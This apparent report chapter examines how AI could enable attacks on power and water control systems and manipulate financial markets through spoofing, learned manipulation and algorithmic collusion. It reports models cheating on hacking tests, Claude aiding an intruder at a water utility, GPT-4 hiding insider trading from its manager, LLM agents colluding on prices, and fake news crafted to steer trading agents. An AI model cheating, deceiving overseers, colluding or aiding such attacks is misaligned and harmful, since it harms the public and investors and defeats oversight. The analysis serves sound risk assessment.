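An earlier analysis by UK AISI is more encouraging about the longer term. Every model it covered sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, but the more capable ones didn't do so more often. AISI concluded that training methods have a large effect. Developers can change their training methods but are unlikely to stop making models more capable.

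Unordered attacks appeared first in tests because of the conditions there, so the tests are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent will attack a stranger. But this is reassuring only while safeguards are in place, and people who order attacks will remove them whenever they can. OpenAI expects attackers to build groups of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, and to improve on them. In August 2026 Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, thought comparable groups of defending agents might be more than a year away, according to CBINEWS.

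## From computer intrusion to physical damage

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 mostly broke into computers that hold information. A power station has many of these, but an intruder could take over all of them without interrupting the electricity supply, because separate computers control the turbines. Engineers call computers that control physical processes *operational technology*. To do physical damage, an attacker has to reach those computers, work out which commands would do harm, and get past safety equipment designed to shut down the plant before it breaks.

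### The layers of an industrial network

Most large plants arrange their computers in layers and restrict the connections between them.

| Layer | What it does | What an intruder must know | What AI supplies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business network | Handles email, payroll and billing | Ordinary hacking | Nearly everything |
| Control network | Shows operators the state of the plant and passes on their commands | How industrial networks are laid out, and which computers matter | A good deal, in laboratory tests |
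| Controllers | Read sensors and operate valves, pumps and switches | How to command the controller, and which change would do harm at this plant | Scripts that send commands; less certainly, the engineering |
| Independent safety equipment | Shuts the plant down when a reading passes a limit | A separate system and its mechanical backups | Little, on public evidence |

Suppose a controller holds the pressure in a power station's boiler at 10 bar. A separate safety controller with its own sensor cuts off the fuel at 12 bar, and a spring-loaded valve releases steam at 13. If an intruder orders the main controller to raise the pressure, the safety controller shuts the boiler down before it can explode. If the intruder also disables the safety controller, the valve still opens, because it is worked by a spring and contains no software. But a shutdown also stops the power station, so the safety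 equipment protects the boiler better than it protects the customers' electricity supply.

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators found their malware after it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

Real sites don't always match the table. Small utilities often connect controllers directly to the internet so that staff can adjust a pump from home, which lets an attacker skip the business network. An intrusion into office computers can also stop machinery that the intruder never touched. When hackers locked Colonial Pipeline's business computers in 2021, the company shut down its fuel pipeline for about five days, partly because it feared the malware would spread.

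### Knowing what to break

Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), most attackers lack the knowledge of process engineering needed to predict what a change in settings will do to the machinery. The article draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026.

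In one of them, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed settings in the refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, was written with similar ambitions but much less skill. An error in its target check makes it delete itself, and the part meant to tamper with the water was never finished. The sabotage tool fast16, which has core components from 2005, is far more sophisticated. It corrupts the results of engineering simulations, and its makers knew enough about nuclear weapons to pick out particular calculations.

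If most attackers are held back by too little knowledge of process engineering, the added risk from AI depends mainly on whether it can supply that knowledge, and better hacking tools alone would make less difference than they seem to.

### The Ukrainian blackouts

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had entered the business networks months earlier through infected email attachments and used stolen passwords to reach the control networks. That day, they used the operators' own control software to open switches at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers, damaged the devices that let staff control substations remotely, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

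Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. The companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months afterwards, but no generator or large transformer needed replacing.

A second attack, in December 2016, cut Kyiv's electricity supply by about a fifth for about an hour. This time malware sent the commands. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective devices, which might have allowed equipment to burn out when operators restored the supply. That attempt failed, but had it worked, Kyiv might have had to wait for new equipment rather than just for a crew to arrive.

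Western governments attribute both attacks to Russian military intelligence, and similar groups remain active. ProcessOnline's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports Dragos's finding that one group spent 2025 mapping control loops (a sensor, a controller and the valve or switch it operates) across US infrastructure. Another group tried to disrupt distributed energy systems in Poland.

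AI could shorten the months of study that such attacks require and let the same staff prepare attacks on thirty companies instead of three. Each company's local crews could still drive to its substations to restore power. An AI-assisted version of the 2015 attack would therefore probably black out a much larger area without lasting much longer, unless it also damaged equipment.

### AI in the attacks of 2026

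The clearest case of AI directing an attacker towards machinery comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder broke into nine government bodies, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. At Monterrey's water utility, the intruder was looking for data until the network turned out to contain a gateway to the industrial systems. Claude identified the gateway as a valuable target and, when told to attack it, tried to guess the passwords. The attempt failed, and the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything behind the gateway.

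At Monterrey, Claude recognised a gateway, which takes knowledge of industrial networks, but nothing there tested whether it knew enough about compressors to wreck one. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in concluding that the model supplied exactly the ingredient whose absence has kept such attacks rare. Claude probably does know something about compressors, since developers train such models on a great deal of engineering text. The details of a particular plant are often in drawings and manuals on its own network, which an AI agent could read far faster than a person.

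In August the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other federal agencies warned of a threat to Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the standard kind of industrial controller. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who disguise AI-generated scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies think the attackers are studying sites and testing their tools so that they can cause disruption later.

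The agencies report no damage, and they neither name the attackers nor explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. They write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools. Their account is strong evidence that attackers now use AI against controllers, because five agencies endorse it and describe the activity as current, but it is weak evidence that attackers can learn from AI how to wreck a plant. It is worrying that the targeted controller models include versions built for safety functions, because at a site where one controller runs both the process and its protection, the safety layer isn't independent.

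### The July attacks on water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. US intelligence agencies judged that Iran, then at war with the United States, was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states soon reported incidents. The attackers changed settings and passwords on internet-connected controllers, which left operators unable to monitor or control some of their equipment.

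The plant in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, went offline. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, while the water tower supplied residents. Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, kept its system running throughout. They add that the state counted a system as "impacted" if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone lost water. The count of 30 therefore measures how widely the attackers got in, but is a poor measure of the disruption they caused.

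The more serious cases involved flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert by the FBI and EPA, the two federal agencies handling the reports. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, but officials had no evidence that it had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

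Neither the federal alert nor these press reports mention AI, so the July attacks provide no evidence about it. The attackers may still have used it, but they hardly needed it. Dragos's head of intelligence told the Inquirer that such attackers look for small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords. The attacks are good evidence that a hostile state can reach many water systems in two days by simple means.

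The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, which may have let the attackers reuse methods that had already worked. Attacking utilities with different networks would have taken more work. AI may reduce the protection this variety provides, because an agent can work out each network separately.

### What the laboratory tests add

Models have quickly become better at attacking simulated industrial networks. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared models released up to February 2026 on two simulated networks. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on an office network. The attack on the industrial network, Cooling Tower, had only seven steps, but the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 and none got past three. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview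 could sometimes complete all seven steps.

In October the consultancy Booz Allen published a test of AI models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and made equipment move. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. This is the best laboratory evidence that AI can cross the layers between the edge of a network and physical equipment, though Booz Allen sells security services and moving a machine is much easier than destroying one.

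The security company Frenos tested planning instead. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a stated objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten built a complete plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos classed as frontier models did so in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best non-American open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 percent. The study included 2,520 attempts at complete plans.

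Frenos also sells security, and it didn't name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. More importantly, a sensible-looking plan can still fail at the first password, as happened in Monterrey. On the other hand, Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better software would have raised the scores.

The open-weight result may matter most, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. If the model's attempts were independent, five attempts would produce at least one complete plan about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.638⁵). But someone would still have to recognise which of the five was sound, and that takes much of the engineering knowledge the attacker hoped not to need. The Frenos tests are therefore moderate evidence that models help skilled attackers and weak evidence that they help amateurs.

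### What makes an outage catastrophic

When a power line fails, the power it carried shifts to other lines. Suppose three lines can carry 100 megawatts each and are carrying 60 each. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is within their limit. If all three had been carrying 80, the remaining two would need to carry 120 each, so protective switches would disconnect them too and the area would lose power. An attack that disables one line can therefore cause no outage on a mild spring day but a *cascading outage* in a heatwave, when air conditioning raises demand.

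A blackout can cover a huge area and still be short. In April 2025 a cascade of failures not caused by hackers cut off power to mainland Spain and Portugal. The equipment was largely intact, and operators restored nearly all of the supply within about 16 hours, even though they had to rebuild the grid in pieces because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Recovery from damage to large transformers would take much longer, because manufacturers build them to order, delivery often takes two years or more, and there are few spares.

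A ten-day power cut is much worse than ten separate one-day cuts because backups run out. A mobile phone mast has batteries for some hours, a water tower holds perhaps a day's supply, and a hospital generator usually has fuel for a few days. Fuel deliveries then depend on pumps that need electricity, and on payment systems that need both electricity and working phone networks.

Texas experienced some of this in February 2021, when cold weather cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, some of them for days. Gas facilities lost electricity and could no longer supply the power stations that burned their gas. About half of the state's residents had to boil their water. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, and estimates of the economic loss run from 80 to 130 billion dollars, including damage from frozen pipes. So an outage in one state during severe weather can approach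 or pass the MIT survey's financial threshold while the death toll stays thousands of times below the survey's threshold for deaths. A blackout would probably have to last for months across much of a large country to kill a million people.

### The Lloyd's and Cambridge scenario

*Business Blackout*, published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, gives the best-known estimate of the cost of a cyberattack. In its scenario, malware goes undetected in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States until one summer day, when it damages 50 generators. The blackout leaves 93 million people without power, some for up to 24 hours and others for weeks. It costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario.

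A rough calculation helps explain the figure of 243 billion dollars. In 2015 the US economy produced about 150 dollars per person per day, so if 93 million people produced nothing for a day, the loss would be about 14 billion dollars.

| Average time without power | Share of output lost | Immediate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | All | 14 billion dollars |
| 4 days | Half | 28 billion |
| 4 days | All | 56 billion |
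| 14 days | Half | 98 billion |

All 93 million people would have to stop work for more than 17 days to lose 243 billion dollars this way, far longer than most of them spend without power in the scenario. Most of the estimate must therefore come from knock-on effects. The Cambridge model compares five years of national output with what the economy would have produced without the attack, so it includes lost trade and losses to suppliers in states that never lost power.

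The rough method works reasonably well for the accidental blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them for a day or two. At the output per person of the time, one lost day for 50 million people comes to about 5.5 billion dollars, and the blackout cost the United States an estimated 4 to 10 billion. Nobody has a comparable check on the knock-on effects of a blackout lasting weeks. They might be smaller than the model's estimate, because factories can catch up on delayed orders, or larger if firms leave the region. In the standard version of the scenario, immediate losses alone would probably fall short of the survey's 100 billion dollars.

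The scenario's boldest assumption is that the attackers damage 50 generators. Such damage is physically possible. In a US government test in 2007, engineers wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands to its controls. But that was a single machine that they had set up themselves. The scenario's attackers have to do something similar at many power stations with different equipment and owners, and stay hidden until the chosen day. In Ukraine, skilled attackers with months of access to three companies damaged no generators. Lloyd's and Cambridge called their scenario improbable but technologically possible, and intended it as a stress test for insurers.

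The 2015 scenario predates AI agents, and its human attackers spend months studying the grid. Agents that can explore many control networks at once make that preparation more plausible now than it was then. The evidence from 2026 gives much less support to the idea that attackers could destroy the generators.

### Shortening an outage

The response in July worked because utilities could still run their equipment by hand, but they might not have been able to do so for a week. Only 15 percent of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Automation is part of the reason, because companies that no longer need people at their substations have fewer staff to send when equipment must be run by hand.

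The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation and take controllers off the public internet. They also recommend checking that a backup is clean before restoring it, because a plant that restarts with the attacker's changes in place may fail again. AI can help reconstruct an attack. PNNL, a US government laboratory, used its AI tool ALOHA to defend a simulated water treatment plant against an attack of more than 100 steps (PNNL, 2026). The work took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack normally takes weeks.

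## How trading algorithms manipulate prices

A market manipulator needs only a trading account, while a hacker who wants to stop a turbine must first break into a network. The account is enough because an exchange shows each order to other traders without knowing whether whoever placed it intends to trade. Much of the trading on large exchanges is now automated, so manipulators mostly deceive other people's software. Some trading software can also learn to manipulate prices, or to act much like a cartel, even if nobody instructed it to.

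### A false order in the book

Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $10.00 and the best offer to sell is $10.02, with 500 shares on each side. 100 of the shares offered at $10.02 belong to one trader. She could sell them immediately at $10.00, but she wants the extra two cents per share. So she adds an order to buy 1,500 shares at $10.00, which she intends to cancel.

Traders often judge demand by the *volume imbalance*:

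(V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

Here V_b is the number of shares people want at the best buying price, and V_a is the number for sale at the best selling price. The imbalance was zero before the false order. Now it is (2,000 − 500) / (2,000 + 500), or 0.6. Other programs treat this as a sign that the price will rise, so they buy at 10.02. The trader's 100 shares sell, and she cancels the false order. She gains two dollars, so the trick is worthwhile only if a program repeats it many times.

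*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) measured how often orders for Apple shares traded within a second on the Nasdaq exchange in April 2023. An order to sell at the best price had a 12.9 percent chance when the book was balanced and a 19.1 percent chance when it was buy-heavy, meaning that the imbalance was above one third. A buy-heavy book also reduces the manipulator's main risk, which is that somebody accepts the false buy order. A buy order had a 15.0 percent chance of trading within a second in a balanced book and an 11.8 percent chance in a buy-heavy one. Most of these imbalances were presumably genuine, however, and a false one may work less well if other traders become suspicious.

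### Spoofing in a simulated market

Michael Wellman, who contributed the market scenario to the Arizona workshop, published a model of spoofing with Xintong Wang in the same year. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulates markets of 28 or 65 traders in a single security whose true value fluctuates around 100,000 price units. Each trader has only a rough estimate of that value. Some ignore the order book and set prices from their own estimate and a random margin. Others also look at which recent orders were filled, estimate the chance that an order at each price will be filled, and choose the price with the highest expected gain.

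The manipulator keeps a false order to buy 200 units just below the best buying price and moves it whenever that price changes. The other traders deal in one unit at a time, so sellers always have a better offer to accept and the false order never trades. Wang and Wellman ran each market 20,000 times in pairs, with and without the false orders but with the same random events, so any difference had to come from the spoofing.

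Prices rose in every market where some traders learned from the order book. The rise tended to keep growing if most traders were learners, because each learner's higher offer seemed to confirm what the others believed. Traders who ignored the book partly corrected the price when they were the majority. The effect also tended to level off or fade towards the end of trading, as traders gathered more evidence about the true value.

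To measure the profit from spoofing, Wang and Wellman had the manipulator buy one unit at a low price, push the price up with false orders, and sell. The table compares this profit with that of the same strategy without false orders. The other traders' gains and losses come from separate runs, which Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) report in an extended version of the study.

| Traders | Profit without false orders | Profit with them | Change for all traders who learn from the book | Change for all who ignore it |
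|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 201.8 | 206.1 | −184 | +19 |
| 65 | 46.3 | 50.5 | −238 | +40 |

In the smaller market, spoofing earned the manipulator about 4 extra units and cost everyone else 165, nearly 40 times as much. A real manipulator would trade more than one unit of the asset, so the true ratio is probably lower. The 165 units are less than 1 percent of the roughly 18,400 that the traders could have gained at most from trading with one another. Wellman's worst case, in which markets stop performing their basic functions, would take far more damage than this.

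Reading the order book was usually worthwhile. In most settings without spoofing, markets with traders who learned from it produced larger total gains and more accurate prices. When Wang and Wellman added spoofing and let traders change strategy, fewer traders used the order book, but in most settings some still did because it was profitable. Manipulators can therefore expect to keep finding victims, which is a good reason to doubt that spoofing will die out by itself.

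An exchange could protect these traders by hiding part of the order book. Wang and colleagues tested hiding the best one, two or four price levels on each side, which forces the manipulator to place false orders further from the prices at which people trade. This greatly reduced the distortion. But hiding more than two levels could lead many traders to stop using the book, and prices became less accurate in volatile markets.

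### Why detectors go out of date

The blue team in Arizona wanted to catch manipulators by comparing their orders with a database of known tricks. Wang and Wellman, in *Market Manipulation* (2020), examined what happens when the manipulator adapts. They trained a neural network to distinguish a spoofer's orders from those of a *market maker*, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. They trained a second network to alter the spoofer's orders as little as possible while making them pass for a market maker's. After each rewrite, they retrained the detector on the disguised orders.

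| Orders | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining | Effect on price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | Not applicable | 100% | 1.00 | 411 |
| First rewrite | 0.59% | 100% | 0.50 | 362 |
| Second rewrite | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 310 |
| Third rewrite | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | 303 |
| Same strategy without false orders | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0 | 324 |

A detector that had caught all the original spoofing missed more than 99 percent of the spoofing in the first rewrite. It had learned one spoofer's habits, such as always placing large orders just behind the best price, and spoofers can change their habits.

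But each disguise made the spoofing less effective. Smaller orders on both sides of the book look more genuine partly because they mislead other traders less, and orders at more competitive prices are more likely to trade by accident. By the second rewrite, the manipulator would have earned more without any false orders. Regulators might therefore make spoofing unprofitable by retraining their detectors often, even if they miss some cases.

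The 100 percent figures are far too optimistic for a real regulator, who won't receive a labelled copy of each new trick and has few confirmed examples of spoofing, which is why Wang and Wellman used simulated orders. But their manipulator could practise against the regulator's own detector, which a real regulator would keep secret. They acknowledge that a cleverer disguise might preserve more of the manipulation's effect, and their small networks are primitive by 2026 standards. The most reliable finding is that a detector quickly becomes useless if nobody retrains it.

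### Manipulation that nobody programmed

A person had designed the deception in those simulations, but Cartea and colleagues showed that a learning algorithm can discover it by trial and error. They modelled a market maker that leaves its decisions to such an algorithm, which is rewarded for trading profit and penalised for holding a large position, whether it has bought too much or sold too much. At each step the algorithm can place a small or large order on either side of the order book, trade immediately at a worse price, or do nothing.

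Suppose a trading algorithm holds shares that it would be better off selling. Selling immediately costs half the *spread*, the gap between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers ask. Waiting for a buyer at the lowest asking price earns half the spread, but a buyer may not come. If the algorithm happens to place a large buy order first, buy orders outweigh sell orders in the order book, and its next sell order is more likely to trade. After enough trials, it can learn to place a buy order and then a sell order, even though nobody gave it that sequence as an option.

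The researchers proved that this will happen for some sizes of the penalty if sell orders are more likely to trade than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy one. Apple's figures for a buy-heavy book, given earlier, meet the first condition. Apple also meets the second, because in a sell-heavy book a sell order for its shares had a 10.5 percent chance of trading within a second, compared with 22.0 percent for a buy order. Both conditions also held for Amazon and Intel, and over periods of half a second and five seconds.

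The proof applies to any algorithm that eventually finds the best strategy, whatever its learning method. But it doesn't show that any firm uses a penalty in the dangerous range. The model also assumes that other traders keep responding to imbalances in the same way however often they are fooled, whereas some traders in Wang and Wellman's markets stopped relying on the order book. The incentive to manipulate disappears as the spread approaches zero, because traders then gain nothing by waiting for a better price.

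### Collusion without an agreement

Algorithms can also learn to limit their trading in ways that benefit them all at other investors' expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* with two algorithmic speculators that know what an asset will be worth at the end of each trading period. In the simulated market, noise traders buy and sell at random, another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below its long-run average, and a market maker sets the price.

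Suppose the asset is worth *d* more than its average price, and each unit the speculators buy raises the price by λ (lambda). If the two compete, each buys d/(3λ) units, the price rises by two thirds of *d*, and each earns a profit of d²/(9λ). If they act as a cartel, each buys only d/(4λ) units, the price rises by half of *d*, and each earns d²/(8λ), or 12.5 percent more. But either could earn still more by buying extra while the other held back, so a cartel normally needs some way to stop its members from cheating.

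Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with *Q-learning* algorithms, a simple kind of AI that keeps a table of estimated values. Each entry, Q(s, x), is the estimated long-run value of making a trade of size *x* in situation *s*. After each trade, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit from the trade, and the last term is the value of the best trade available in the next situation, s′. The number ρ (0.95 in the main simulations) sets how much future profit counts, and α (0.01) sets how quickly new results displace old ones. For example, if the old estimate is 100, the trade earns 7 and the best next trade is worth 100, the new estimate is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (7 + 0.95 × 100), or 100.02. At first the algorithm often trades at random to find out what works, then it increasingly chooses the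 trade with the highest estimate.

The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They nevertheless earned more than competing speculators would, in one of two ways.

| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | There is little random trading, and investors who ignore news are a large presence | There is a lot of random trading, or few investors who ignore news |
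| What keeps trading restrained | Aggressive trading by both after a suspicious price | Both have stopped trying aggressive trades after unlucky results |
| What happens if researchers force one algorithm to trade more | It gains at first, then both trade aggressively and lose profit | It gains at first, then returns to its old strategy, and the other doesn't react |
| Effect of more random trading | Weakens collusion | Strengthens it |

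An algorithm can punish the other speculator only if the price reveals what the other did. If the last price was further from its average than the asset's value would explain, somebody probably traded too much, and both algorithms respond with aggressive trades that reduce profits for both. They do this because an aggressive trade has the highest value in their tables after such a price, not because they reason about cheating. Even that value is low, so the algorithms learn to avoid trades that lead to such prices. When the researchers removed the last price from the information the algorithms used, the excess profit disappeared.

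Learning bias, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", is a different mechanism that leads both algorithms to trade cautiously, as members of a cartel would. A large trade does especially badly when random buyers push the price the wrong way. One such loss can lower the algorithm's estimate of the trade's value so much that it stops making that trade, and it then gets no new results to correct the estimate. After a lucky result, the algorithm overestimates the trade's value but keeps making the trade until the luck averages out. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, which steers the algorithms away from large trades.

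When there was little random trading, the algorithms captured about 75 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn. A perfect cartel would earn only 12.5 percent more than competing traders, so the algorithms' profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. Nearly all the money came from the investors who ignored news. Prices also reflected less information about the asset's true value, and it became harder to trade without moving them. These harms build up slowly, unlike those of a crash.

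Collusion through learning bias looks fragile, because a speculator with a better algorithm could take profit from a rival that had given up too early. With the lowest α that Dou and colleagues tested, which makes an algorithm forget most slowly, the excess profit fell to between 10 and 20 percent of what a cartel would gain. They argue that firms may all prefer simple algorithms, since competing to build better ones would leave every firm with less. In a further experiment, algorithms that could choose their own α did settle on high values. Real trading firms can't easily see which algorithms their rivals use, and they spend heavily on improving their own, so they seem less likely to hold back than the simulated ones.

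### Traders built on language models

Language models can trade without such training, and they can also read news and write messages. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 agents set the prices of competing products. The agents soon set prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered those prices.

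*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested models as buyers and sellers in a simulated metals market. Sellers colluded much more when they could message one another, and they started sooner when pressed to make more profit. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion. Using different models didn't always reduce it, although sellers running Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more than those running GPT-4.1. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studied product pricing, also found that mixing models didn't reliably prevent collusion. These results suggest that regulators can't rely on variety among firms' software to prevent it.

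Manipulators can mislead trading agents through the text those agents read as well as through the order book. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cover, a program wrote fake financial news and refined it according to how a trading agent reacted. The agent took 69 percent of the fabricated stories into account, and 26.7 percent led it to trade differently. In another, a learning algorithm controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. It learned to mislead a trader that followed public sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50 percent without placing any false orders.

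### Proving intent

The law usually defines manipulation by intent. In US futures markets, spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. A cancellation alone proves little, because traders also cancel for ordinary reasons. A market maker, for example, has to withdraw old offers whenever the price moves. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95 percent of Nasdaq orders placed at a set price, and that half of all such orders last less than a second.

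When a person has designed the deception, prosecutors can examine the design. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first US criminal trial for spoofing, after the programmer he had hired testified that the large orders were decoys. There would be no such witness if an algorithm had learned the sequence of orders by itself. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, the algorithm sometimes does better when its misleading order is filled. Such an order still deceives other traders, but it falls outside the American definition of spoofing because its owner is happy to have it filled.

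One way round the problem is to judge conduct. Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2021), in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, focus on "uneconomic trading", roughly trading that makes sense only because it benefits another position. An investigator could ask whether the order for 1,500 shares would have been worth placing if the trader had not had 100 to sell. A firm can often suggest an innocent reason, such as reducing its risk elsewhere. But with a simple learning algorithm, the investigator could calculate from its table of values whether the algorithm does better when the large order trades or when it doesn't. That would be more direct evidence than investigators usually have about a person's motives, though large neural networks have no such table to inspect.

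Regulators can also make firms responsible for what their algorithms do. European rules require firms to test that their trading algorithms don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. Testing is probably the most practical answer to learned spoofing, because a firm can use ordinary market data to check for the conditions that Cartea and colleagues found. It is less effective against collusion, which may appear only when several firms' algorithms learn together.

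Competition law has a similar difficulty, since it normally requires an agreement. In a column on the work of Dou and colleagues, Brown (2025) asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results, namely profits above the competitive level and an opportunity to gain by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's objection to the word is reasonable, but the investors on the other side lose money whether or not the behavior is called collusion. Another proposal, discussed by the economist Joseph Harrington, is to define collusion as high prices maintained by rewards and punishments. That would cover algorithms that punish each other, but not those that have merely learned badly, and it is hard to see how a law could forbid bad learning.

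A language model's written reasoning is poor evidence of its intent. In an experiment described by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 received an insider tip while acting as a trader under pressure. It used the tip in most runs and rarely admitted this to its manager. Ren and colleagues recommend judging agents by records that the agents can't alter, such as the information they received and the approval behind each order. None of the studies they reviewed kept everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The US banking guidance on model risk issued in April 2026 doesn't cover AI agents.

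### Evidence from real markets

The obvious objection to most of this research is that simulated markets are too simple. Dou and colleagues' algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle on a strategy. At a thousand periods a second, that would take between about six hours and 19 months of uninterrupted trading. While learning, each algorithm also tried every trade size at random more than a million times, which would be ruinously expensive with real money. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation instead, but without its rivals' algorithms to train against.

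But some of the simplifications make collusion harder. The algorithms could remember only one past period, and collusion through punishment became stronger when they had more information about the past.

Spoofing also happens in real markets. Wang and colleagues cite a study of Korean stock-market data that identified individual accounts. It found that investors distorted the order book by placing orders that had little chance of trading, usually in volatile shares of smaller companies. In 2020 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in precious metals and US Treasury markets, where its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of deceptive orders over about eight years. These cases involved people who meant to deceive, so they don't show that algorithms learn to spoof unprompted.

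The best field evidence of learned collusion comes from petrol stations, not financial markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where only two stations competed, profit margins rose if both had adopted it, but not if only one had. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software. The result also may not carry over to financial markets, because a petrol station can see its rival's price, whereas a speculator has to guess who moved the market.

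There is hardly any field evidence for language models. In a live contest covered by Ren and colleagues, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and most lost money. Economists have standard measures of whether traders move together, but none of the studies in the survey applied them to AI agents in a live market. A firm can't calculate these measures from its own records alone, because those records don't show what other firms' agents were doing at the same time.

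## How a trading shock could become a financial crisis

Spoofing and collusion take a little money from many investors, but a financial crisis also harms people who have never traded a share. Banks stop lending, businesses can't raise money or make payments, and workers lose their jobs. Share prices can fall a long way without causing a crisis. A fall can cause one if it ruins firms that owe money to others, or if it leaves everyone so unsure which firms are ruined that they stop dealing with one another.

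### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large US companies and were worth about 4.1 billion dollars. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Frightened traders buy and sell more, so this rule could make the program sell faster as conditions got worse.

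High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts at first, but they rarely hold much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders they identified never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. After 13 minutes the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1 percent of their morning level.

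At 2:45 p.m. in New York, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010) of CME Group, which owns the exchange. Traders could still place orders during the pause, and prices steadied when trading resumed, though some shares kept falling for a while. In 20 minutes, traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from where the shares had started. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were almost back to normal.

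The crash reversed so quickly because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares were falling, and plenty of investors had the cash to buy them cheaply. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades. The timing probably helped too, because if the fall had come five minutes before the market closed, brokers might have used the low prices to work out how much their customers owed, and some customers would have had to sell the next morning.

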